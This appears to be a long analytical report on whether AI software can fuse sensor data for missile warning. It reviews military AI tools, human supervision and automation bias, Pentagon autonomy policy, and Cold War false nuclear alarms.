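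Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each of the three is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A mistake in the first step is a particular problem because the other tools may then plan a response to the wrong object. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and gave no error rates.

A Space Force officer led the crew in a later round. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed the trials as they ran, with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force therefore has the measurements, but the article gives no speeds or error rates.

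Several participants argued that battle managers face the same difficulties in air and space because they have to absorb a lot of data and set priorities quickly in both. That is a good reason to expect similar displays and planning aids to help in both domains, but it has little bearing on whether software can tell a warhead from a decoy, which depends on the sensors and the physics.

### Space Force software for warning and tracking

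The Space Force already uses software for jobs much closer to the Synthesis Engine's. According to Space Operations Command, a missile warning squadron in Colorado accepted the data-processing part of FORGE, the ground system for warning satellites, on 23 September 2025.

SciTec (2025), which developed FORGE's processing software, said the Space Force had used prototype competitions to buy individual parts of the system, so DIU's approach has a precedent that led to working software. Matt McHugh, a SciTec executive quoted by SpaceWar, said the company had put AI and machine learning "throughout the stack". He claimed this let crews detect "more and stealthier threats sooner" and track them for longer.

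This is plausible, but more sensitive software may also pick up more reflections and noise, so the claim means little without a false-alarm rate. FORGE also works at an earlier stage than the Synthesis Engine probably would. It processes the satellites' own data, so even excellent results would not show how well software can combine those data with radar tracks and intelligence reports.

For objects in orbit, the Space Force uses software called ATLAS, which matches observations to known objects and detects manoeuvres. Ayre reports in *ATLAS* that in about six months, the unit using the software processed more than 120 launches and at least 474 re-entries, and generated over 22.4 million sets of orbital data. That is more than 120,000 sets a day, so the software can handle a heavy workload, but these figures don't show how many observations it matched to the wrong object or how many manoeuvres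 it missed. It is also unclear how much of the work involves AI.

Newer tools come from a Space Force laboratory in Colorado, the SDA TAP Lab, where companies develop software with military staff. In *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms*, Erwin (2026) reported that the Space Force was increasingly using commercial data and AI to predict whether foreign satellites might threaten American ones. This is close to what DIU wants, but the predictions are hard to score. If software predicts that one satellite will approach another and the approach never happens, the software may have been wrong or the operator may have changed the plan.

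One of the few prototypes with a published result used weather-satellite data to detect a launch of SpaceX's Starship. Autonomy Global's *The Data Science Innovation Hub Powering the U.S. Space Force’s Digital Defenses* puts the detection time at 53 seconds. This was a single launch of a very large rocket from a known site at an announced time. Detection time also doesn't measure false alarms, since a program that raised an alarm every 50 seconds would have detected the launch just as quickly. The launch was in June 2024, so the result is too old to show what current tools can do.

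### Getting intelligence into the cockpit

A stronger claim comes from the Iran war. On the first day of the US operation, Epic Fury, a small team in Air Force Special Operations Command realised that Iranian defences endangered its drones and other aircraft, and then put together an AI tool. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports what the command's head, Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, told a Senate committee about the tool.

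The tool took Top Secret intelligence, converted the relevant parts to the lower Secret level and sent them to cockpits and drone control stations. Conley said this took two to three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for people. That would be within DIU's five-second limit. The tool also addresses one of the main obstacles to the Synthesis Engine, the barriers between classified networks.

Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. The senators did not get a number, and one would be difficult to calculate because analysts would need to compare flights that received the intelligence with similar flights that did not. By the time Seck's article appeared, hostile fire over Iran had brought down two US aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. Such low losses are consistent with Conley's claim, but weak Iranian air defences or cautious flight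 plans could also explain them.

Conley also did not give an error rate. Software that lowers the classification of intelligence can reveal a secret source or remove a detail the pilot needed. People supervised the process without approving every step, and two or three seconds would leave them very little time to catch either mistake.

As Conley described it, the tool passed on intelligence that the United States already had. Its use is good evidence that AI can help deliver warnings faster, but weaker evidence that AI can identify a threat from raw data.

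### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, does more of that work. It combines data from many sources on one map and uses AI to pick out possible targets, which people then review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. These include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, so Maven's inputs are closer to the Synthesis Engine's than those of any other tool with a public record.

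CSIS also reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as they could have managed before they had it. That speed is impressive, but the figure does not show how many of the targets were correct, and even a 1% error rate would mean about ten wrong targets in a day.

Much of the gain probably comes from having software collect the data, which is also the Synthesis Engine's first task. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathered the data instantly, an hour's work would take less than two minutes, even with no faster analysis. His figures are from memory, not measurement, but they show how an AI system could save a lot of time without judging threats better than people do.

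In the best-known comparison, a US Army corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Maven cannot be credited with the whole difference, because other technology had also improved since 2003 and an exercise is easier than a war. CSIS adds that Maven has improved a great deal since the exercises.

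Missile warning would still demand more speed. An analyst who doubts that a building is a military headquarters can usually ask for another image, but a warning crew with four minutes until a missile lands may have to act on the data it has.

In the first days of the war, a strike on a mistaken target killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed. If old data was the main cause, faster processing would have helped only if the software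 had also shown how old the data was.

Maven's results may also change if its components change. Its language-model features ran on Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026 the Pentagon told suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work after a dispute over restrictions on its use. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. According to CSIS, secrecy rules limit which models can run on classified networks. If Palantir replaces Claude, someone will have to repeat any tests that depended on it.

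### Where officials see progress

*Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a mixed assessment by two senior officials on 5 November 2026. Paul Damchik, an adviser on Army intelligence technology, said AI had proved itself in automated target recognition, where it had taken a large burden off analysts. But he said suppliers had repeatedly overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today".

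Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said that AI helped provide accurate data on time and separate useful signals from noise, citing examples including personnel management and logistics. Hardiman described AI as an aid to people, not a replacement for them.

The Synthesis Engine would need both abilities that Damchik discussed. Recognising a missile from its exhaust resembles target recognition, while finding "hidden patterns" in intelligence reports and predicting an adversary's actions are analysis. On Damchik's account, then, DIU is asking for something that Army intelligence does not yet have. Damchik was speaking from experience on a conference panel and offered no measurements. The comment is also better evidence about the tools in use than about what the newest models could do, because AI is improving quickly and the military takes time to put new models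 on classified networks.

Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general responsible for command software, had recommended starting with narrow uses. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his reason was that operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like in such cases, so they can notice when the software is wrong. This is hard to reconcile with DIU's hope for predictions "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", because analysts would have trouble checking patterns that none of them could see.

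### What the suppliers claim

The companies are more confident, but outsiders can test little of what they claim publicly. The partnerships that Peck mentioned, Northrop Grumman's with Camgian and BAE's with Scale AI, show that the companies expect to sell such products, but they don't show how well the products work.

Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* is more specific, describing language models that help engineers find faults in the software for a planned missile interceptor and AI that generates test cases. Lockheed Martin says this automates much of the checking and shortens schedules. These uses are believable, given how much code AI now writes elsewhere, but they help engineers build a weapon and don't identify threats during an attack. Lockheed Martin also hopes the interceptor will eventually learn from flight and sensor data.

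SciTec's claims about FORGE deserve more weight than these because a warning squadron has accepted the software and uses it. Acceptance means the software met the military's requirements, which is stronger evidence than a company-run demonstration, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

### Independent measurement and secrecy

Independent evidence is scarce. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped to measure the DASH experiments, but it also helped to run the later rounds and belongs to the service that wants the tools. The laboratory studies of tracking algorithms give actual error rates, though mostly from simulations that the algorithms' inventors designed. CSIS cites an April 2025 GAO report from outside the Pentagon, but the report deals with management. GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders,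 had not set concrete goals for measuring progress, and had limited awareness of the lessons from its own experiments.

Secrecy explains many of the gaps. Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs To Bridge Tech Gaps* notes that the military's launch alert data are too highly classified to give to start-ups, so researchers outside the military cannot test their software on real warnings or check another company's results. The Space Force also has good reason not to publish how often its software misses each type of missile, because an adversary could use the figures to choose or design weapons that are harder to detect.

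The lack of public results therefore doesn't mean that the software performs badly or that nobody has tested it. The Pentagon may have detailed error rates for FORGE and Maven, and it may have results that would make the public claims look much less impressive. Officials decide which figures to release and have an obvious reason to choose the good ones.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the gaps in the DASH results, because the Air Force held the 2025 rounds at unclassified sites to make it easier for companies and allies to take part. It could publish the number of plans the judges assessed, the rules they used, and every tool's score without naming the companies. Readers could then see whether the 97% came from thousands of plans or a few dozen, and how much lower the other tools scored.

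## How much time would it save, and what would people still decide?

DIU's 5-second limit doesn't include the sensor's work or the time people need to read an alert, perhaps check it, and decide what to do.

### A time budget

The table shows how the time might divide up for two missile flights. Every duration except DIU's 5 seconds is an assumption.

| Step | 5-minute flight | 30-minute flight |
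|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Sensor system processes and relays the data | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Synthesis Engine produces an alert | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Crew checks the alert | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Time left to respond | 2 minutes 45 seconds | 27 minutes 45 seconds |

Meeting DIU's 2-second goal would add 3 seconds to the last row, which is 1% of the shorter flight and less than 0.2% of the longer one. Halving the time the crew spends on its check would add 30 seconds.

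The total saving could be much larger than 3 seconds. If a crew now needs two minutes to compare reports on separate screens, software that did the job in 5 seconds would save nearly two minutes. But DIU has not published how long the job takes today, so outsiders can't calculate the gain. The DASH experiments don't show this either, because they mostly timed planning.

How much the last 3 seconds matter depends on who or what receives the result. A missile moving at 7 kilometres a second travels 35 kilometres in 5 seconds and 14 kilometres in 2. At a distance of 2,000 kilometres, a radar beam one degree wide reaches about 17 kilometres to either side of its centre. If the missile is crossing the beam, a radar pointed at where it was 2 seconds ago would still find it, but one pointed at where it was 5 seconds ago would miss.

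Software can correct most of this error by predicting how the missile has moved since the measurement. This works well for a coasting warhead but less well for a glider that has just started to turn. A glider accelerating sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, moves 250 metres off its predicted path in 5 seconds and 40 metres in 2 seconds. Both errors are tiny compared with the width of the radar beam, but the difference matters for an interceptor that must hit its target directly.

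Even 2 seconds is too slow for the end of an interception, when the interceptor and its target may be approaching each other at several kilometres a second. At that stage, the interceptor needs its own sensor or a dedicated radar. The Synthesis Engine could be more useful earlier, for deciding when to launch and roughly where to aim. If an interceptor averages 2 kilometres a second, launching it 3 seconds sooner lets it travel 6 kilometres further by a given moment.

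A national leader would hardly notice a difference of 3 seconds. Someone who reads four words a second gets through 12 words in that time, and deciding how to respond to an attack would involve at least a short conversation.

### One alert, three arrangements

In the 5-minute example, the alert appears 75 seconds after launch. Suppose the alert is for a type A missile heading for an air base, with a confidence score of 85%. The missile will land in 225 seconds, and people at the base need 90 seconds to reach shelter, so the warning has to go out within 135 seconds.

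If an analyst must approve each alert, the base gets no warning until the analyst does so. In 135 seconds, the analyst could check whether the satellite and radar reports describe the same object, whether anyone had announced a test launch and whether the burn time fits type A. A phone call to the radar crew might take half of that time. If 20 missiles take off together, the analyst has less than 7 seconds for each alert and will probably approve them as a group. That is sensible if the missiles all belong to one attack, but it means nobody has checked most of the alerts.

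With a human on the loop, the software might wait 10 seconds and then warn the base unless a supervisor stops it. The supervisor has time to read about 40 words and notice an obvious mistake, such as a launch point inside a friendly country, but not to call anyone. Distraction delays real warnings when an analyst has to approve them, but it lets false ones through when a supervisor has to stop them.

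In an automated workflow, the base receives the warning as soon as it is ready. An analyst can still spend two minutes checking the warning and then cancel it, but by then everyone at the base will be in a shelter. Sheltering for a false alarm may be acceptable when the warning only sets off a siren.

DIU doesn't say who could switch the software between arrangements, or whether it should switch by itself when alerts arrive faster than people can approve them.

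### Automating an alert and automating a response

Sending an alert automatically is much less risky than acting on it automatically. Suppose that acting on a false alert costs C, that failing to act on a real one costs L, and that acting would prevent the whole loss. If the alert has a probability p of being right, acting is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L)

Pointing a radar at an empty patch of sky does little harm. If missing a real missile would be 99 times as bad as a wasted search, the radar should look whenever the probability of a missile is above 1%. If the object might instead be a friendly aircraft, and killing its crew would be nine times as bad as letting a missile through, the probability has to exceed 90% to justify firing. An alert with a 9% chance of being right, like those from the single sensor in the earlier base-rate example, would justify the radar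 search but not the shot.

These thresholds work only if the confidence scores are well calibrated. It also matters whether people can undo the action. A radar can turn back almost at once, but a satellite that dodges a supposed attacker cannot recover the fuel it burned, and crews usually can't call back an interceptor.

Whether a person must approve alerts is a separate question from who decides on the response. The Synthesis Engine could send alerts automatically to a crew that must approve every shot. It could also require an analyst to approve an alert that then triggers an interceptor launch without further checks. The analyst would in effect have approved the shot, perhaps while believing they were only confirming a track. DIU does not list the actions that its automated C2 workflows could include.

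### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which combines a radar, control software and interceptors, could operate largely automatically during the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

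Part of the problem was that the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, were broad enough to include a descending aircraft. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The battery's crew also had little other information. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was working on its own. Its communications equipment was still in transit and its operators were newly trained, according to another FlightGlobal (2004) article. The Tornado carried "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query, but the equipment had probably lost power without the aircraft's crew noticing. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told the British parliament that no single cause explained the incident.

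On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The two mistakes amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%.

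The Board found that the IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also criticised the links between Patriot and other air defence systems, which could not reliably share data or work out which tracks belonged to the same aircraft. This supports the case for something like the Synthesis Engine, because a battery with a better picture of the air traffic might not have fired.

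The Board also criticized Patriot's operating rules, displays and software. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach the Board thought suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more oversight and control by operators, a reliable IFF system, and protected corridors for returning aircraft.

Giving officers more control over launches would not have been enough without different training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". An officer with the authority to stop a launch could still have had no good reason to doubt the software.

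### Too much trust and too little

The general in charge of the Army's air defence branch worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can make people miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or follow the software's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched gauges during a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, while those without it noticed the same events 97% of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the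 students knew the gauges were reliable.

These percentages come from students in a simple simulation, so they would not carry over directly to a trained warning crew. But professional pilots made similar errors in another simulator study by the same group, which suggests that experience alone doesn't prevent them. The students could also easily check the aid against the gauges, while someone supervising the Synthesis Engine might have no independent source to check it against, because the software would already have combined all the sources.

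People can also trust software too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

False alarms have a similar effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so if a quarter were real, they responded to about a quarter. This can be disastrous when threats are rare. In the earlier example, a single sensor raised about 110 alerts, about 10 of them real. A crew that matched its response rate to that share would respond to about 10 alerts, and if it couldn't tell which were real, it would catch only about one of the 10 threats.

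A real crew would have other evidence and would not choose at random. Still, the two kinds of error call for different remedies. If people trust the software too much, requiring them to record their own judgement before they see its score may help. This takes time, and it would make things worse for a crew that already ignores good alerts. That crew needs fewer false alarms, or at least scores that reliably identify the worst of them.

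Exercises that mix true and false alerts, like the test of explanations suggested earlier, would also show which problem a crew has. A supervisor who stops 5 of 100 false alerts and 5 of 100 real ones makes the system no better at telling them apart, even though a human is on the loop.

### Are people too slow?

Some analysts think people will have to hand over more of these decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that human operators won't be able to process the data or match the pace of future wars, and that the US military should start experimenting with autonomous systems now. It also calls for careful evaluation of how these systems behave and where they fail. Its evidence comes mainly from drone warfare in Ukraine, where operators can often postpone an attack.

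The case for automation is stronger in missile defence, because the defender cannot choose when to act. If 20 missiles will arrive within a minute and a person needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, the approvals alone take over three minutes. More operators help only if they can divide up the targets without firing at the same one.

Bode and Watts, by contrast, argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that supervision at this speed is only nominal. They examined air defence accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, and found that automation had gradually left operators with a minor role in decisions about particular targets. Operators often lacked the time, the wider information or the understanding of the software they needed to question it.

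Hawley (2017) drew a similar conclusion in *Patriot Wars* after decades of work on Patriot as an Army psychologist. Hawley argues that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. But that is also an argument for better training, and Hawley does not rule out that people can supervise such systems well.

The two sides are partly talking about different situations. In a mass attack on a base, almost everything coming in fast is a threat, and a delay for approval may get people killed, whereas in Iraq in 2003 almost everything in the air was friendly. The best arrangement depends on the share of objects that are threats, which can change within minutes. The arrangement should also differ between the Synthesis Engine's two jobs, because there is usually more time to check an unexplained satellite movement than a missile launch.

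People can also make some decisions in advance. A commander might allow automatic fire for the next hour, but only inside a certain area and only at objects moving faster than 2 kilometres a second. No aircraft in service flies that fast, so the rule would protect friendly aircraft as long as the speed measurement was right. The commander would have time to think about the rule and ask for advice. But nobody can foresee every situation, and a supervisor who has only a few seconds may not notice when the rule no longer fits.

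Pressure for faster decisions is growing outside missile defence too. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool for choosing targets and reports concerns about the power and governance of such software. A commander still chooses from the options, but if new ones arrive every few seconds, he or she may have no more time to check them than the analyst with 20 alerts.

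### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that Pentagon policy calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control. A person therefore does not have to approve every shot. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official gives an assurance that a human is always in the loop. That may describe current practice, but the policy does not require it.

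Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, even if an operator can stop it. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive this review.

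The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for ordinary responses. These systems must target objects, not people. The exemption already reflects part of the argument that people are too slow, but it is for "local defense" and might not cover interceptors defending a whole country.

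The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", so it probably would not cover the Synthesis Engine if the software only showed alerts to a crew. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to track and identify possible targets or point them out to operators. If the Pentagon built the Synthesis Engine into a missile defence system, the directive could apply to it as part of that weapon. If an interceptor then fired at whatever the software identified, with no operator selecting the target, the combined system would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

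The same software could therefore fall into any of these categories, depending on its connections and settings. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to a similar problem with existing weapons, some of which can act autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of the policy for using them. DIU's requirements do not mention the directive.

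If the directive did apply, it would add several requirements missing from DIU's request. The Pentagon would have to test the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and operators would need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Changes made after the first operational tests would need suitable new tests, which could conflict with DIU's preference for software that retrains and deploys its models automatically. These requirements would apply even to a prototype once the military put it into operational use, because the directive would then count it as fielded.

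The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, three weeks before bidding for the Synthesis Engine closed. No new version was public by early December, although the Pentagon may have revised the policy without publishing it.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned against a rushed rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains a section on notification of waivers under the directive, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists as enacted. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel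 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported further proposals in the summer, while the rewrite was pending. Separate US policy requires human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

CSIS wants the new version to define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human action, including software that directs other weapons. Under that definition, a Synthesis Engine that chose targets for interceptors would need its own review. One that only issued warnings would still be exempt, so the Pentagon would need to reconsider the exemption whenever someone connected the software to a weapon.

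## What has happened when a warning was wrong?

The most dangerous false alarm is one about a nuclear attack. DIU's solicitation does not mention nuclear command and control, so any link between the Synthesis Engine and nuclear warning is an inference. The main basis for it is that the satellites that detect short-range missiles also watch for a nuclear attack on the United States. Software that combined their data for one purpose could later be used for the other.

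False indications were routine during the Cold War. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,850 "missile display conferences" in the 18 months to June 1980, or about seven a day. These were calls between command posts, mostly about harmless detections or changes to the sensors. Only 147 dealt with possible threats to North America, and officers raised four alarms to the next level, which brought in senior commanders. One came from a Soviet training exercise in which one of the missiles launched seemed to be heading for the United States. Another came from a falling rocket body that a radar misidentified as a missile, and computers caused the other two.

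### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that assesses such warnings, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

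An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, and then called again to correct the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when the aide called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. This second-hand account comes from the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates.

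Defence Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a calmer account in a memo that White House aide William Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers, noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Some satellites and radars sent them data directly as well as through NORAD's computers, and those sensors were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that officials judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

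NORAD then banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without notice. The Air Force also built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The Synthesis Engine would need a similar separation, because DIU favours bidders who can generate simulated threats, and these would look as real on a live display as the simulated missiles did in 1979.

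### A 46-cent chip, 1980

Shortly before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs what happened next using declassified records, which disagree on some details.

| Minutes after the first display | Event |
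|---|---|
| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | The Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
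| 32 | The conference ends |

At one point a display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were getting different numbers.

The fault was in a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens were correct throughout, and its staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other command posts.

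A hint of the problem had come six days earlier, when false missiles appeared for a few seconds on displays at SAC and a backup command post. Until then NORAD had kept no records of such computer errors, although its staff thought they happened two or three times a year. The error returned on 6 June, while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The Pentagon ended its conference after four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

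The repairs were simple. NORAD changed the format of the test messages, installed software to compare each outgoing message with the data behind it, and gave its staff a display of the messages they were sending. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. In the meantime, people at the command posts could use a secure telephone link to override false computer data, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon.

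Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarm had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war and called the order for bomber crews to start their engines prudent. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions seem fair. The crews could easily shut the engines down again, but SAC gave the order before anyone knew whether the missiles existed.

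### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow where the Soviets checked warnings from a new set of satellites. One satellite reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, trace the probable cause of the false alarm to sunlight. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the long path through the air would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But high clouds sit above much of that air. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds over Montana and the satellite lined up so that the clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, where it would have looked like rocket exhaust.

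*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) reports that Petrov took less than five minutes to decide that the alarm was false. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system had flaws. He also pointed out that Soviet ground radars had found nothing, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm. The radars could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, which left about 15 minutes of warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. Five minutes into the alert, the radars would have found nothing even if the attack had been real. Petrov's decision therefore depended mostly on his idea of how a war would start, and it would have been wrong if the United States had planned a small first strike.

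The Soviet military apparently added a satellite in geostationary orbit the next year. It observed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight could not produce a mirror-like reflection towards both satellites at once. Engineers also rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

It is still unclear how close the alarm came to causing a war. Chatham House has argued that it could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. Podvig told Russia Matters in 2020 that standard Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on home territory before launching. If so, a launch would have required an actual explosion and the involvement of several people besides Petrov.

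### A research rocket, 1995

The radar that raised the alarm on 25 January 1995 was working properly. It detected a real four-stage rocket off the coast of Norway, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. The rocket's altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, puts its peak altitude at 1,453 kilometres, about as high as an intercontinental missile flies. Russian officers had reason to worry about even a single missile, because a nuclear explosion high above them could blind their radars before a larger attack.

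Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crew apparently never heard about it. According to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, a Russian foreign ministry official said his ministry had told the defence ministry about the launch on 28 December and again on 30 December.

The alarm ended when the rocket's path showed it was not heading for Russia. Most accounts say this took minutes, though one Russian newspaper put the whole crisis at about half an hour. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's flight with his generals. Podvig doubts that the alarm got that far. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day and rates the danger three out of ten.

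There is no official account to settle the matter. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* noted ten years later that Russia had never disclosed the details, and that its military saw the alarm as proof that the system worked. The consequences are also hard to trace. When Norway launched a similar rocket in January 1999, Russia detected it and judged it harmless, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In December 2000, Russia and the United States agreed to tell each other about planned launches to reduce false warnings, but *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001) does not attribute the agreement to the 1995 alarm.

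### What a second kind of sensor can show

The United States has long checked for missile attacks with both infrared satellites and ground radars, which detect different physical signals. This practice is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo that moves like a missile. In 1960, the rising Moon set off a false alarm at an American radar in Greenland. An infrared satellite would have detected no launch.

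Historians and officials often credit this check with stopping false alarms. The four cases support that only in part.

| Alarm | Source of the error | What other sensors contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Test data in NORAD's computers | Direct satellite and radar data showed no attack |
| 1980 | Chip in NORAD's message equipment | Direct satellite and radar data showed no attack |
| 1983 | Sunlight in an infrared sensor | Little, because it was too early for radars to detect an attack |
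| 1995 | People misinterpreted a correct radar track | Nothing, according to the published accounts |

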